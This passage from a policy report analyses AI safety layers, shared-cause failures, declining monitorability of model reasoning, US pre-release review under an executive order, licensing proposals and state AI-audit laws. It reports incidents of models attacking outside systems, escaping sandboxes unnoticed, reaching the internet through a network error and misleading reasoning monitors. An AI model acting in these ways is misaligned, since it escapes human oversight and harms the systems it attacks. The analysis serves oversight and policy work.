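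The psychologist James Reason pictured such layers as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes representing the conditions in which each layer fails. If a hazard passes through one slice, the next usually stops it, but an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes open briefly, as when a tired operator misreads a dial. Others are weaknesses that designers or managers created long before and that can go unnoticed for years.

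The open internet connection was a hole of the second kind, and it lined up with several others. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that accompany its released models so that it could measure Claude's full ability. Switching them off is safe only inside a sealed environment. The instructions did not limit where Claude could search. Neither company had checked the connections thoroughly beforehand or was watching the logs closely enough to notice. The last layer was Claude's judgement, which Anthropic had weakened by telling Claude that no real system was within reach.

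Clearer instructions might have helped. In AISI's tests of Astra, attacks on outside targets nearly disappeared when the instructions prohibited using the internet. That was a different model, but an instruction is very easy to add and would not have depended on the connection being closed.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Aircraft engineers multiply the failure rates of two computers only if the computers fail independently. A common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several layers at once, breaks that rule. Let c be the probability of a shared cause that defeats all three layers. When it is absent, the layers fail independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The probability that all three fail is

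c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Suppose each layer fails 10% of the time and the shared cause occurs 2% of the time. Then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02098

or about 2.1%. With no shared cause it would be 0.1%, so a fairly rare common problem makes total failure 21 times as likely. The same calculation shows how little extra layers can add.

| Number of layers | All fail, with no shared cause | All fail, with a 2% shared cause |
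|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

The second layer is valuable in both columns. If the layers share the same weakness, adding more after the third hardly helps, because the total can't fall below 2%. Halving the failure rate of all three layers would lower the total only from 2.1% to 2.0%, while halving the chance of the shared cause would lower it to 1.1%. For Anthropic, one careful check of the network connection would probably have reduced the risk more than several additional safeguards that assumed the connection was closed.

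The Hugging Face attack shows a different limit of layered defenses. Even if three layers were independent and together let through only one attempt in 1,000, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of 700 separate attempts succeeded. Agents that share what they learn can do better, since each failed attempt may help the next. A developer that tests one agent at a time and then runs thousands together would underestimate the danger.

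### Whether alignment methods fail together

Some layers are built into a model during training. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether the main methods for doing this have the same weaknesses. They examined seven methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail:

- The method costs so much, in money or performance, that developers avoid it.
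- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour.
- Models collude with one another.
- Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Method | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
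|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to traits such as dishonesty | 2 |
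| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker models, then trains a stronger one on the results | 2 |

The first three methods are the cheapest and fit most easily into the way companies now train models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so a developer that uses all three has fewer than three independent protections. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. The only clear weakness they share is the last on the list, which affects every method except Scientist AI.

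Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the counts are their own judgements. Their table marks iterated amplification as resistant to feigned good behaviour and collusion, but their discussion describes it as possibly prone to both, so its count could be four. Two methods that share a weakness also may not fail in the same cases. The analysis leaves out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, the layers that mattered most in the 2026 incidents.

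Their practical advice is still sound. They recommend favouring methods that fail differently from existing ones, even over methods that fail less often. Suppose a monitor misses 100 of every 1,000 harmful actions, and a company can add one of two others. The first misses 50, all among the 100 that already get through, so 50 would still get past both. The second misses 300, but for unrelated reasons, so only about 30 would get past both. The company should choose the second, although it misses six times as many actions as the first when tested alone.

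### Visible reasoning as a shared weakness

Many of the layers around a finished model depend on its visible reasoning, the text in which it plans what to do. Monitors read this text to catch bad intentions, testers read it to learn whether the model suspects it is being tested, and investigators read it after an incident. If the text became less informative, all of these layers would weaken at once.

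This happened on a small scale with Mythos 5. When Anthropic tried new monitors on the three main incidents, those that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case. They accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation because it had repeated the claim so often. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, and the company later said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its beliefs. A second reviewer adds little protection if it reads the same misleading text.

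UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the decline has been faster than they expected.

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could manage only problems that would take such a student up to six minutes. A model that can do this much silently has less need to write down a harmful plan. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this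 over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they show what models can do, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

The institute also tested monitors that see only a model's actions by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Monitoring actions is a useful second layer, but it is becoming less reliable at the same time as the first.

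OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor could catch a model, but these changes also make models more capable, so developers are unlikely to stop using them.

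Researchers hope to eventually read a model's internal activity directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says such methods could one day match or surpass the monitoring of written reasoning, but don't yet. It advises developers to prefer designs that require a model to write out long chains of reasoning. That would preserve a layer of monitoring that works now, but if a rival found a more capable design that reasons silently, a company following this advice would have to forgo it.

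### Measuring the overlap

The case for layers is strong when they fail for different reasons. The number of layers is almost useless without evidence of whether they do, yet developers usually describe their safeguards one at a time. Varied layers also interrupt more legitimate tasks. If three monitors each interrupt 1% of legitimate tasks for unrelated reasons, together they interrupt about 3%, whereas three that make the same mistakes interrupt only 1%. A developer deciding whether to add another layer needs to know how many additional failures it would catch.

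A developer can test this most directly by putting the same harmful actions through every layer, even after one has caught them, and counting how many get past all the layers. Suppose three monitors each miss 118 of 1,000 staged attacks. If their failures were independent, fewer than two attacks would get past all three on average. If 21 do, the monitors probably share a weakness, and the result matches the earlier calculation with a 2% shared cause. These tests need to be large because, by the 3/n limit, 300 attacks with no joint failure would still be compatible with a joint failure rate of 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 attacks with no joint failure.

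Anthropic checked its new safeguards against the three main incidents. The cyber filters that accompany Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filters in the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would have blocked two. The monitors that read reasoning afterwards also caught two. If the Claude Code filters and the monitors both missed the Mythos 5 incident, using them together would still catch only two, but if they missed different incidents, together they would catch all three. Three incidents are too few to show whether these two safeguards tend to miss the same ones, because two unrelated safeguards that each missed one of the three at random would miss the same one a third of the time.

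Staged attacks reveal only the shared causes of failure that someone thought to include. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no solution within its limits. A developer could search for such gaps by making one assumption false at a time. It could open a simulated internet connection, falsify a log or give the model wrong information about its surroundings, then record every safeguard that stops working. Anthropic has since built tests that recreate parts of the incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The models may behave differently on real systems than in a simulation.

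Real incidents can reveal causes that no tester imagined. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by outsiders. To measure how often safeguards fail together, each entry would have to list which safeguards were active, which of them failed and why. The log would also need to include near misses, in which one layer failed and another worked. If it included only cases in which every layer failed, the layers would seem to fail together more often than they do.

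## Government approval before release in the United States

No federal law in the United States requires a developer to prove that an AI model is safe before releasing it. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release, but rules out a compulsory licence. Ten days later the government ended public access to one of Anthropic's models, and then asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of one of its own. The administration finished its rules for these reviews in August but had not published them by mid-October. Critics on the left and the right call the result a licensing system without a law. Others want Congress to establish a licensing system by law. The most detailed proposal for one is modelled on aircraft certification but requires approval at several stages, the first before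 training.

### What the order asks developers to do

The order's reviews concern hacking. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that the National Security Agency (NSA) leads a group that had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests measuring how well a model can attack or defend computer systems. The group also sets how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

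A participating developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get the model before the public does.

The order gives the government no power to block a model's release. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If the NSA found that a model could shut down a power grid, the developer could still release it without breaching the order. Drug law is much stricter. *Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal for certifying AI models, recounts that in 1937 a medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze killed more than 100 Americans.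 The law that followed gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways the voluntary review could miss a dangerous model. A major developer could decline to take part, the government could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short. The government would also hold sensitive details of many companies' models, which would make its systems an attractive target. Because the benchmark measures only cyber ability, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would presumably not be covered.

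### From a request to a green light

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to Fable. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it had done this at the government's request and did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the risk consultancy RANE. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

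Adam Conner describes this sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where he directs technology policy. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do. He thinks the action against Anthropic threatens every other developer, so they can no longer really refuse a government request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reaches the same conclusion. It adds that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to win approval.

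*Certified Safe* makes a more general version of Conner's argument, that any regulator with the power to force a recall also controls releases and is in effect an approval regulator. That goes too far, because NHTSA can order car recalls, yet manufacturers still put new cars on sale without asking it. But car makers can read the federal standards beforehand, whereas a developer that cannot find out what will trigger a shutdown has a much stronger reason to ask for permission first. Conner is therefore right about how the system worked for OpenAI in June, though two companies in one month are weak evidence of a settled practice.

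Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the administration would need a statute to create a compulsory licence lawfully, and that the order invokes none. Courts would probably strike down a licence imposed without one, but they have little to strike down when a company agrees to a request. Conner accepts that the government may have had good reason to act against Mythos. He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule the decision.

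### Rules that few people have read

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework for the voluntary reviews was final and said the administration would discuss it with companies the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

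Conner asks, among other questions, whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters because Britain's AISI supplied some of the most useful evidence on GPT-6 Astra. A US review that excluded AISI could leave the government with less evidence than it would have had without the framework.

If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses the agency considers important. These risks justify hiding the questions but not the review procedure. Learner drivers don't know the route of their test in advance, but they can read the rules of the road, the faults that mean failure and the way to appeal. The government could publish which models it reviews, how long reviews take, who decides and how a developer can challenge the result.

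### Certified Safe: one certificate, several gates

*Certified Safe* describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. Its rules would apply to any model that a company plans to train with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The process would have five phases, and the company would need the agency's approval to move from each phase to the next.

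| Phase | What the company does | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Reports how much computation it plans to use | Whether the model needs certification |
| Before training | Describes the model, the training schedule, the abilities it expects, its safety measures and its security | Whether to grant a training authorisation |
| Training | Tests saved versions of the model and plans the final tests | Whether to accept the requirements, the test plan and the final model |
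| Compliance testing | Runs the agreed tests and submits the results | Whether to issue a deployment card |
| After release | Follows the card and keeps up the required safety and security measures | Whether to order a recall |

The training authorisation depends largely on a forecast. The company predicts the model's scores on various tests at several points during training, with a margin of error for each. If it expects a score of 40% to 50% on a hacking test at the halfway point and the model scores 70%, the company has to revise its later forecasts, and the agency can demand tighter security. If a model matched the best existing systems only a third of the way through, the agency could stop the training. A company therefore risks a pause if it forecasts too low and has to pay for unnecessary safeguards if it forecasts too high.

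The agency judges the forecast and the security of the data centre before training, and judges the model once it can be tested. This partly answers the objection that a developer cannot make a safety case for a model that does not yet exist.

While the model trains, the agency and the company write a certification basis, a list of requirements like the FAA's for an aircraft. Each requirement should be specific enough to test, such as a maximum rate of prejudiced answers on a named benchmark, and the list should cover every serious danger. The agency can add special conditions for unusual abilities. For example, a model that turns out to be able to use the internet by itself might have to obey the files on websites that list which pages automated visitors should avoid. The company also writes a plan that matches each requirement with a test. Doing this work during training, which usually takes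 several months, shortens the wait afterwards.

After the tests, the company receives a deployment card that states where and how it may use the model. A model for trusted employees might face fewer requirements on prejudice than one for the public. The card is the certificate in this scheme, but the company must pass three earlier gates to get it and has duties for as long as the model is in use. People who demand a single certificate, as in aviation, are therefore asking for a mostly staged process, perhaps without realising it.

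*Certified Safe* names five problems with putting its own design into practice:

- Companies might use a model without permission, especially inside the company.
- The agency has to write a list of requirements that is specific, testable and complete.
- Somebody has to invent a reliable test for each requirement.
- A limit based on computation may sweep in models that are safe.
- The process could slow American developers too much.

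The limit can also miss dangerous models. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A dangerous model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and its developer would not have to apply for approval. The agency could make exceptions and require approval for smaller models with unusual features, but only if it knew about them.

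### Who wants approval, and of what

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, called for a similar system on a podcast on 6 October 2026. The Chinese news report *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (IT之家, 2026) describes his argument that drug makers must spend around a billion dollars convincing the FDA before they can sell a product, and that AI companies should face at least as much. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) also covers the proposal. According to *Hinton最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), Hinton does not want to stop AI, and thinks doing so would be impossible and would waste its value to science and medicine. He guessed that the situation could be much worse within one or two years, but said this was only speculation.

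Hinton described a burden of proof but did not describe a test. If Congress closely copied the drug approval process, it would also require government review at more than one stage. A drug company needs the FDA's agreement before it tries a new drug on people, and it usually completes three phases of trials before it can apply to sell the drug.

On 4 December the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposed law by Hamza Chaudhry. It would require independent safety testing before certain AI systems are "used or deployed" and would ban the most dangerous ones. The word "used" suggests that a model would have to be tested before the company's own staff relied on it. The ban differs from the testing requirement because no test result would allow the developer to go ahead.

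In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill under which developers of advanced AI would submit information to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). The technology news site MeriTalk reports that another bill would pause advanced AI development until a new agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Support for government approval crosses party lines. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* describes a letter to Trump from his former strategist Steve Bannon and 60 others, including about three dozen church leaders, who want the government to vet such systems fully before release.

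| Proposal | What the developer must show or provide | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Access to the model, if it chooses to take part | The NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Information for testing and approval | The Energy Department | Before deployment |
| Hinton | That the product is safe | A regulator | Before release |
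| Future of Life Institute | The model, for safety testing | Independent testers | Before use or deployment |
| *Certified Safe* | Credible forecasts and good security, then compliance with each requirement | A new federal agency | Before training, during training and before release |

### What would count as proof

A trial of an asthma drug tests whether the drug helps patients breathe better and what side effects it causes. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, because the same model may write a bedtime story and search a bank's software for flaws.

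*Certified Safe* treats the lack of a complete list of requirements as perhaps its most troubling problem. A list of precise tests may look thorough but omit an important danger. Broad principles leave less out, so the proposal suggests relying on them more at first, while regulators have little experience. But a principle such as "no unreasonable risk", which California's DMV uses for driverless cars, leaves developers unsure what the agency will accept.

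A short testing period limits what reviewers can prove, even when the danger is well defined. Suppose reviewers try 10,000 times a day for 30 days to get a model to help with an attack, and all 300,000 attempts fail. By the 3/n limit, up to one attempt in 100,000 could still succeed. If criminals made a million attempts after release, about ten might work. The true figure could be higher, because criminals may think of methods the reviewers did not try, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

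Supporters of approval can accept all this and still want models reviewed before release. A review that catches a model which gives dangerous help once in 100 attempts is worth having, even if it cannot detect one that does so once in a million. But it would be a mistake to treat approval as proof of safety in general. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, and two colleagues wrote that "pre-deployment testing alone cannot identify all AI risks", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Ho wants lawmakers to combine checks before release with a system for reporting harm afterwards, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill lacks.

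### Models that never leave the company

A rule that requires approval only before release does not cover a developer's internal use of a model. *Certified Safe* would require permission for internal use too, but lists secret use first among the problems with its proposal. A regulator can notice a huge data centre because it costs so much to build, but would find it much harder to notice that 50 engineers had started using a finished model a month early. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report such use.

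The technology analyst Ben Lorica is sceptical of new AI regulation, considers catastrophe unlikely and generally prefers to apply existing laws to each industry. Yet in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) he supports rules for internal models that would require developers to monitor their agents for unauthorised activity, report serious incidents and reassess their security regularly. He supports this with the example of an internal OpenAI model that exploited a network error in September to reach the internet, after which the company paused some training.

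Lorica doubts broader proposals. A ban on AI that improves itself would need a definition, and he asks whether it would cover a coding agent that merely speeds up a training program. He also doubts a proposal to make companies release a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in their own research. His argument is good, because millions of people asking for recipes and homework help would reveal little about what the model would do with access to the company's training systems. The rule would also expose the public to a model before its makers knew it well. Lorica thinks it is more practical to require a specific evaluation before a model helps build the next one, provided someone other than the developer sets the standard.

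### The cost of delay

RANE warns that holding back American models could slow innovation and help Chinese companies win customers abroad. A delay also hurts users at home, such as a hospital that has to wait for a new model it could have used to repair its software. Lorica considers short delays for safety testing a reasonable compromise.

The length of each review matters more than the number of reviews. If the government took 30 days to review each new version, the public would always be 30 days behind, but the gap would not grow. If a review took six to ten months, as the FDA's review of a drug application usually does, users would receive a model with faults that its maker had already corrected. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, the company would have finished two newer versions before the agency decided on the first. An agency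 could avoid this by authorising certain updates in advance, as the FDA does for medical software.

Hinton's figure of a billion dollars for testing is harder to defend. *Certified Safe* projected in 2024 that training a single leading model would cost a billion dollars by 2027. Spending the same amount on tests would roughly double the cost, which the largest developers could perhaps afford but almost nobody else could. His main demand, that the developer should have to prove its case, does not depend on the amount. A better rule would base the amount of testing on what the model can do and how widely the company plans to release it.

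### Who controls the gate

Regulators can come to serve the companies they oversee. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models, so they may depend on the developers' staff, as the FAA depended on Boeing's. He has heard the suggestion that private firms could do the testing, like credit rating agencies, but he would prefer something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation with a long tradition of testing how products fail. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the rating agencies to rate their securities, and many bad mortgage investments received top grades.

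The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that if government approval is the only thing keeping a company from earning revenue, the government can extract concessions. These may begin as sensible safety measures and end as control over what a model is allowed to express. Conner fears the same from the present administration, which has been fighting Anthropic in court. He points out that under secret rules the government could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, though he does not claim that this has happened.

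The NSA also has a conflict of interest. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model may be reluctant to find it unfit for release, or may prefer to keep others from using it.

Secrecy makes all these problems worse, because outsiders cannot tell a sound decision from a favour. It also helps large companies, because a start-up cannot design a model to meet rules that only its competitors have read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the government largely left developers of open-source models out of its preview of the framework, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5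 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends legislation, since the next president could easily reverse an executive order. A statute could give a rejected developer written reasons and the right to challenge them in court, though it would not prevent favouritism.

### Foreign and open models

A developer in China is unlikely to submit its unreleased model to the NSA, and no American agency can stop it from publishing the weights. Ropes & Gray expects that even companies in friendly countries may hesitate to submit models to a US intelligence agency. An American approval requirement can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability but cannot prevent it. If a foreign developer published an equally capable model eight months later, holding back the American one would give defenders at most eight months to prepare.

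Eight months could still be valuable if hospitals and power companies used them to repair their systems. Without a programme for those repairs, the main effect of a delay would be that American developers lose customers. Theft could eliminate the advantage, since a foreign government that copied the weights would have the model at once. *Certified Safe* therefore puts its security checks before training, and these checks are useful even to people who care more about competition with China than about safety.

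Approval before release is also most useful for open models. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the order of 12 June would have come too late. A light review may be enough for a hosted model, because a regulator can reverse its release, but the case for a thorough examination beforehand is much stronger for an open model. Yet the developers of open models are the ones who have mostly not seen the rules.

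## Independent verifiers and certificates that expire

A government that does not want to examine AI models itself can leave the work to private auditors. California passed two laws in September 2026 that set rules for such auditors but do not require anyone to hire one. Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028. Researchers have also proposed audits whose findings lapse when the system changes, which would replace one long certificate with a series of shorter ones. One reason to keep checking is a mathematical result from October 2026, which shows that no finite test can rule out harm by an adversary who waits until the system is certified. Evidence from other fields suggests that outside checks can work but often fail when a company chooses and pays its own checker.

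### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405 on 9 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law, companies, universities, non-profits and individuals that audit AI for others can apply for a new status, independent verification organisation (IVO). The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. It must consider whether applicants can assess an AI system's risks, employ enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, says the law takes effect on 1 January.

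California will therefore approve auditors rather than AI models. Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods, and the law sets no maximum level of risk for a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains that a June draft would have created a commission to write a minimum standard for legal compliance and a stricter one for safety. Legislators dropped the commission and both standards.

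AB 1405 covers auditors who check the internal controls that companies use to comply with state law on AI. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a public register before they sell or conduct such an audit. Under the independence rules described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor cannot assess a system it helped to build, and its staff cannot seek a job with the company during the audit. The auditor also cannot assign anyone who had significant responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft barred auditors from joining the company for a year after the audit, but the final law does not. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

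Auditors must list in their reports anything they could not examine, which should discourage them from presenting a quick look as a full inspection. But each report goes to the company that paid for it, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it.

An audit gives developers little legal protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises an early draft of the bill, in which certification created a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer had taken reasonable care. If a certified chatbot had told a gardener to mix two chemicals and the fumes had injured her, the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful, and she would have had to overcome that assumption. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" her case. The developer can show it to the court, but her lawyer can point to any faults it found.

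Dropping the presumption removed the strongest reason to seek certification. It also removed the risk that developers would look for the most lenient certifier to protect themselves from lawsuits. Demand for certification will now depend on whether customers, insurers and courts care about audits.

BSA, a software industry group, objects that California is regulating verifiers before deciding where it needs verification. It fears that people will come to expect a state-designated verifier even where another kind of check would work better. The state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups earlier opposed AB 1405 partly because AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked professional standards. That is a good reason to build the profession before making audits compulsory. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she sees the laws as a first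 step towards requiring more audits.

### Illinois and Virginia

Illinois has already made yearly third-party audits compulsory for some AI developers. Dougherty (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July and that the audit requirement is the first of its kind in the country. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies it to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if the developer and its affiliates took in more than $500 million the year before.

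The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's rules, which include publishing a safety framework and complying with it. This is different from checking whether the model is safe, because a developer could pass by following an undemanding framework.

The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on site without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the larger penalty is less than 0.6% of the revenue of any company the audit rule covers.

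Virginia considered licensing verifiers. VPAP's *SB384* (2026) describes a bill under which the state's information technology agency would have issued the licences. The act in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) only required a legislative commission to study the idea and report by 1 November 2026.

| | California | Illinois | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an outside audit? | No | Yes, every year, if they are large enough | No |
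| Who may do it? | Registered auditors, some of which may also be IVOs | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Not decided |
| What must be public? | Details of the auditor and its methods | A summary and a redacted report | Nothing |
| When do the main rules start? | IVO criteria by 2028, compulsory registration in 2029 | 2028 | No scheme yet |

### How much an audit can prove

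Two auditors may both report that a developer's safeguards work, even if one spent a week reading documents and the other spent a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor may see | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
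| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, its written reasoning, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about its training and organisation |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Also samples of training and test logs, records of computer use, past incidents, full safety cases, and staff in several departments | That nobody is deliberately deceiving it |
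| AAL-3, high | Several years | Also the internal workings of every model, and anything else that causes concern | Much less, though a serious deception could still succeed |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, hardware and decision-making | Almost nothing, since the aim is to rule out any deception that matters |

Brundage and colleagues recommend that frontier developers in general meet AAL-1 and that the most advanced soon meet AAL-2. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, well short of the few weeks typical at the lowest level.

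They also want auditors to examine the whole company. Even an accurate audit of only the public product may miss the main danger, such as an internal model with fewer restrictions or poorly protected model weights. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so an audit of ChatGPT would not have covered them.

The levels measure how confident an auditor is in a finding, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. A buyer who sees "AAL-3" on a brochure may not realise this, so the level should always appear beside the finding. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and might gain from more auditing, although the paper proposes a body to oversee the auditors.

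### A certificate that loses part of its force

An audit finding can become misleading within days if the developer gives its model a new tool, loosens a filter or sends some customers' questions to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as safety culture, return after a major release or serious incident, and use software to watch for everyday changes.

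In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) adds that each piece of evidence should list what it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. He acknowledges that nobody has tested whether this leads to better decisions.

Suppose a furniture shop has an AI assistant that can pay refunds of up to £200 without asking staff. In March an auditor issues a 12-month certificate based on four findings.

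| Finding | Evidence in March | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rarely pays a refund that the customer is not owed | No wrong payments in 600 test conversations | The shop gets a new model, or changes its instructions or tools |
| It does not reveal one customer's details to another | No leaks in 300 attempts | The shop gets a new model or gives it more data |
| It cannot pay more than £200 | The payment system blocked 50 larger payments, whatever the assistant wrote | The shop changes the payment system |
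| Staff investigate complaints within two days | Interviews and six months of records | The shop changes its procedure, or 12 months pass |

In July the shop's supplier replaces the model. The first two findings lapse that day, and the auditor downgrades the certificate. The assistant may now only recommend refunds, and staff must approve each one.

That night the auditor's software runs 100 of the refund tests, and the new model wrongly pays four refunds. The March tests supported an error rate of no more than 0.5%, by the 3/n limit. At that rate, the chance of four or more mistakes in 100 tests is less than 1 in 500, so the new model is almost certainly worse. The shop rewrites the assistant's instructions. The auditor then runs 600 new refund tests and 300 new attempts to extract data, finds no failures, and restores the full certificate. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the interviews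 or retest the payment system.

If this takes two weeks and the shop gets 1,000 refund requests a month, staff must check about 500 requests, which takes 25 hours at three minutes each. If half of those requests are undeserved, the faulty model would have paid about ten of them, at a cost of up to £2,000. The downgrade is therefore worthwhile, but not by a wide margin. It would be much easier to justify for an assistant that could pay £20,000.

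All this depends on someone noticing that the model has changed. At AAL-2, auditors would record a statistical signature of the model they tested and compare it with the one in use, which could reveal a change the supplier didn't announce.

### An adversary who waits

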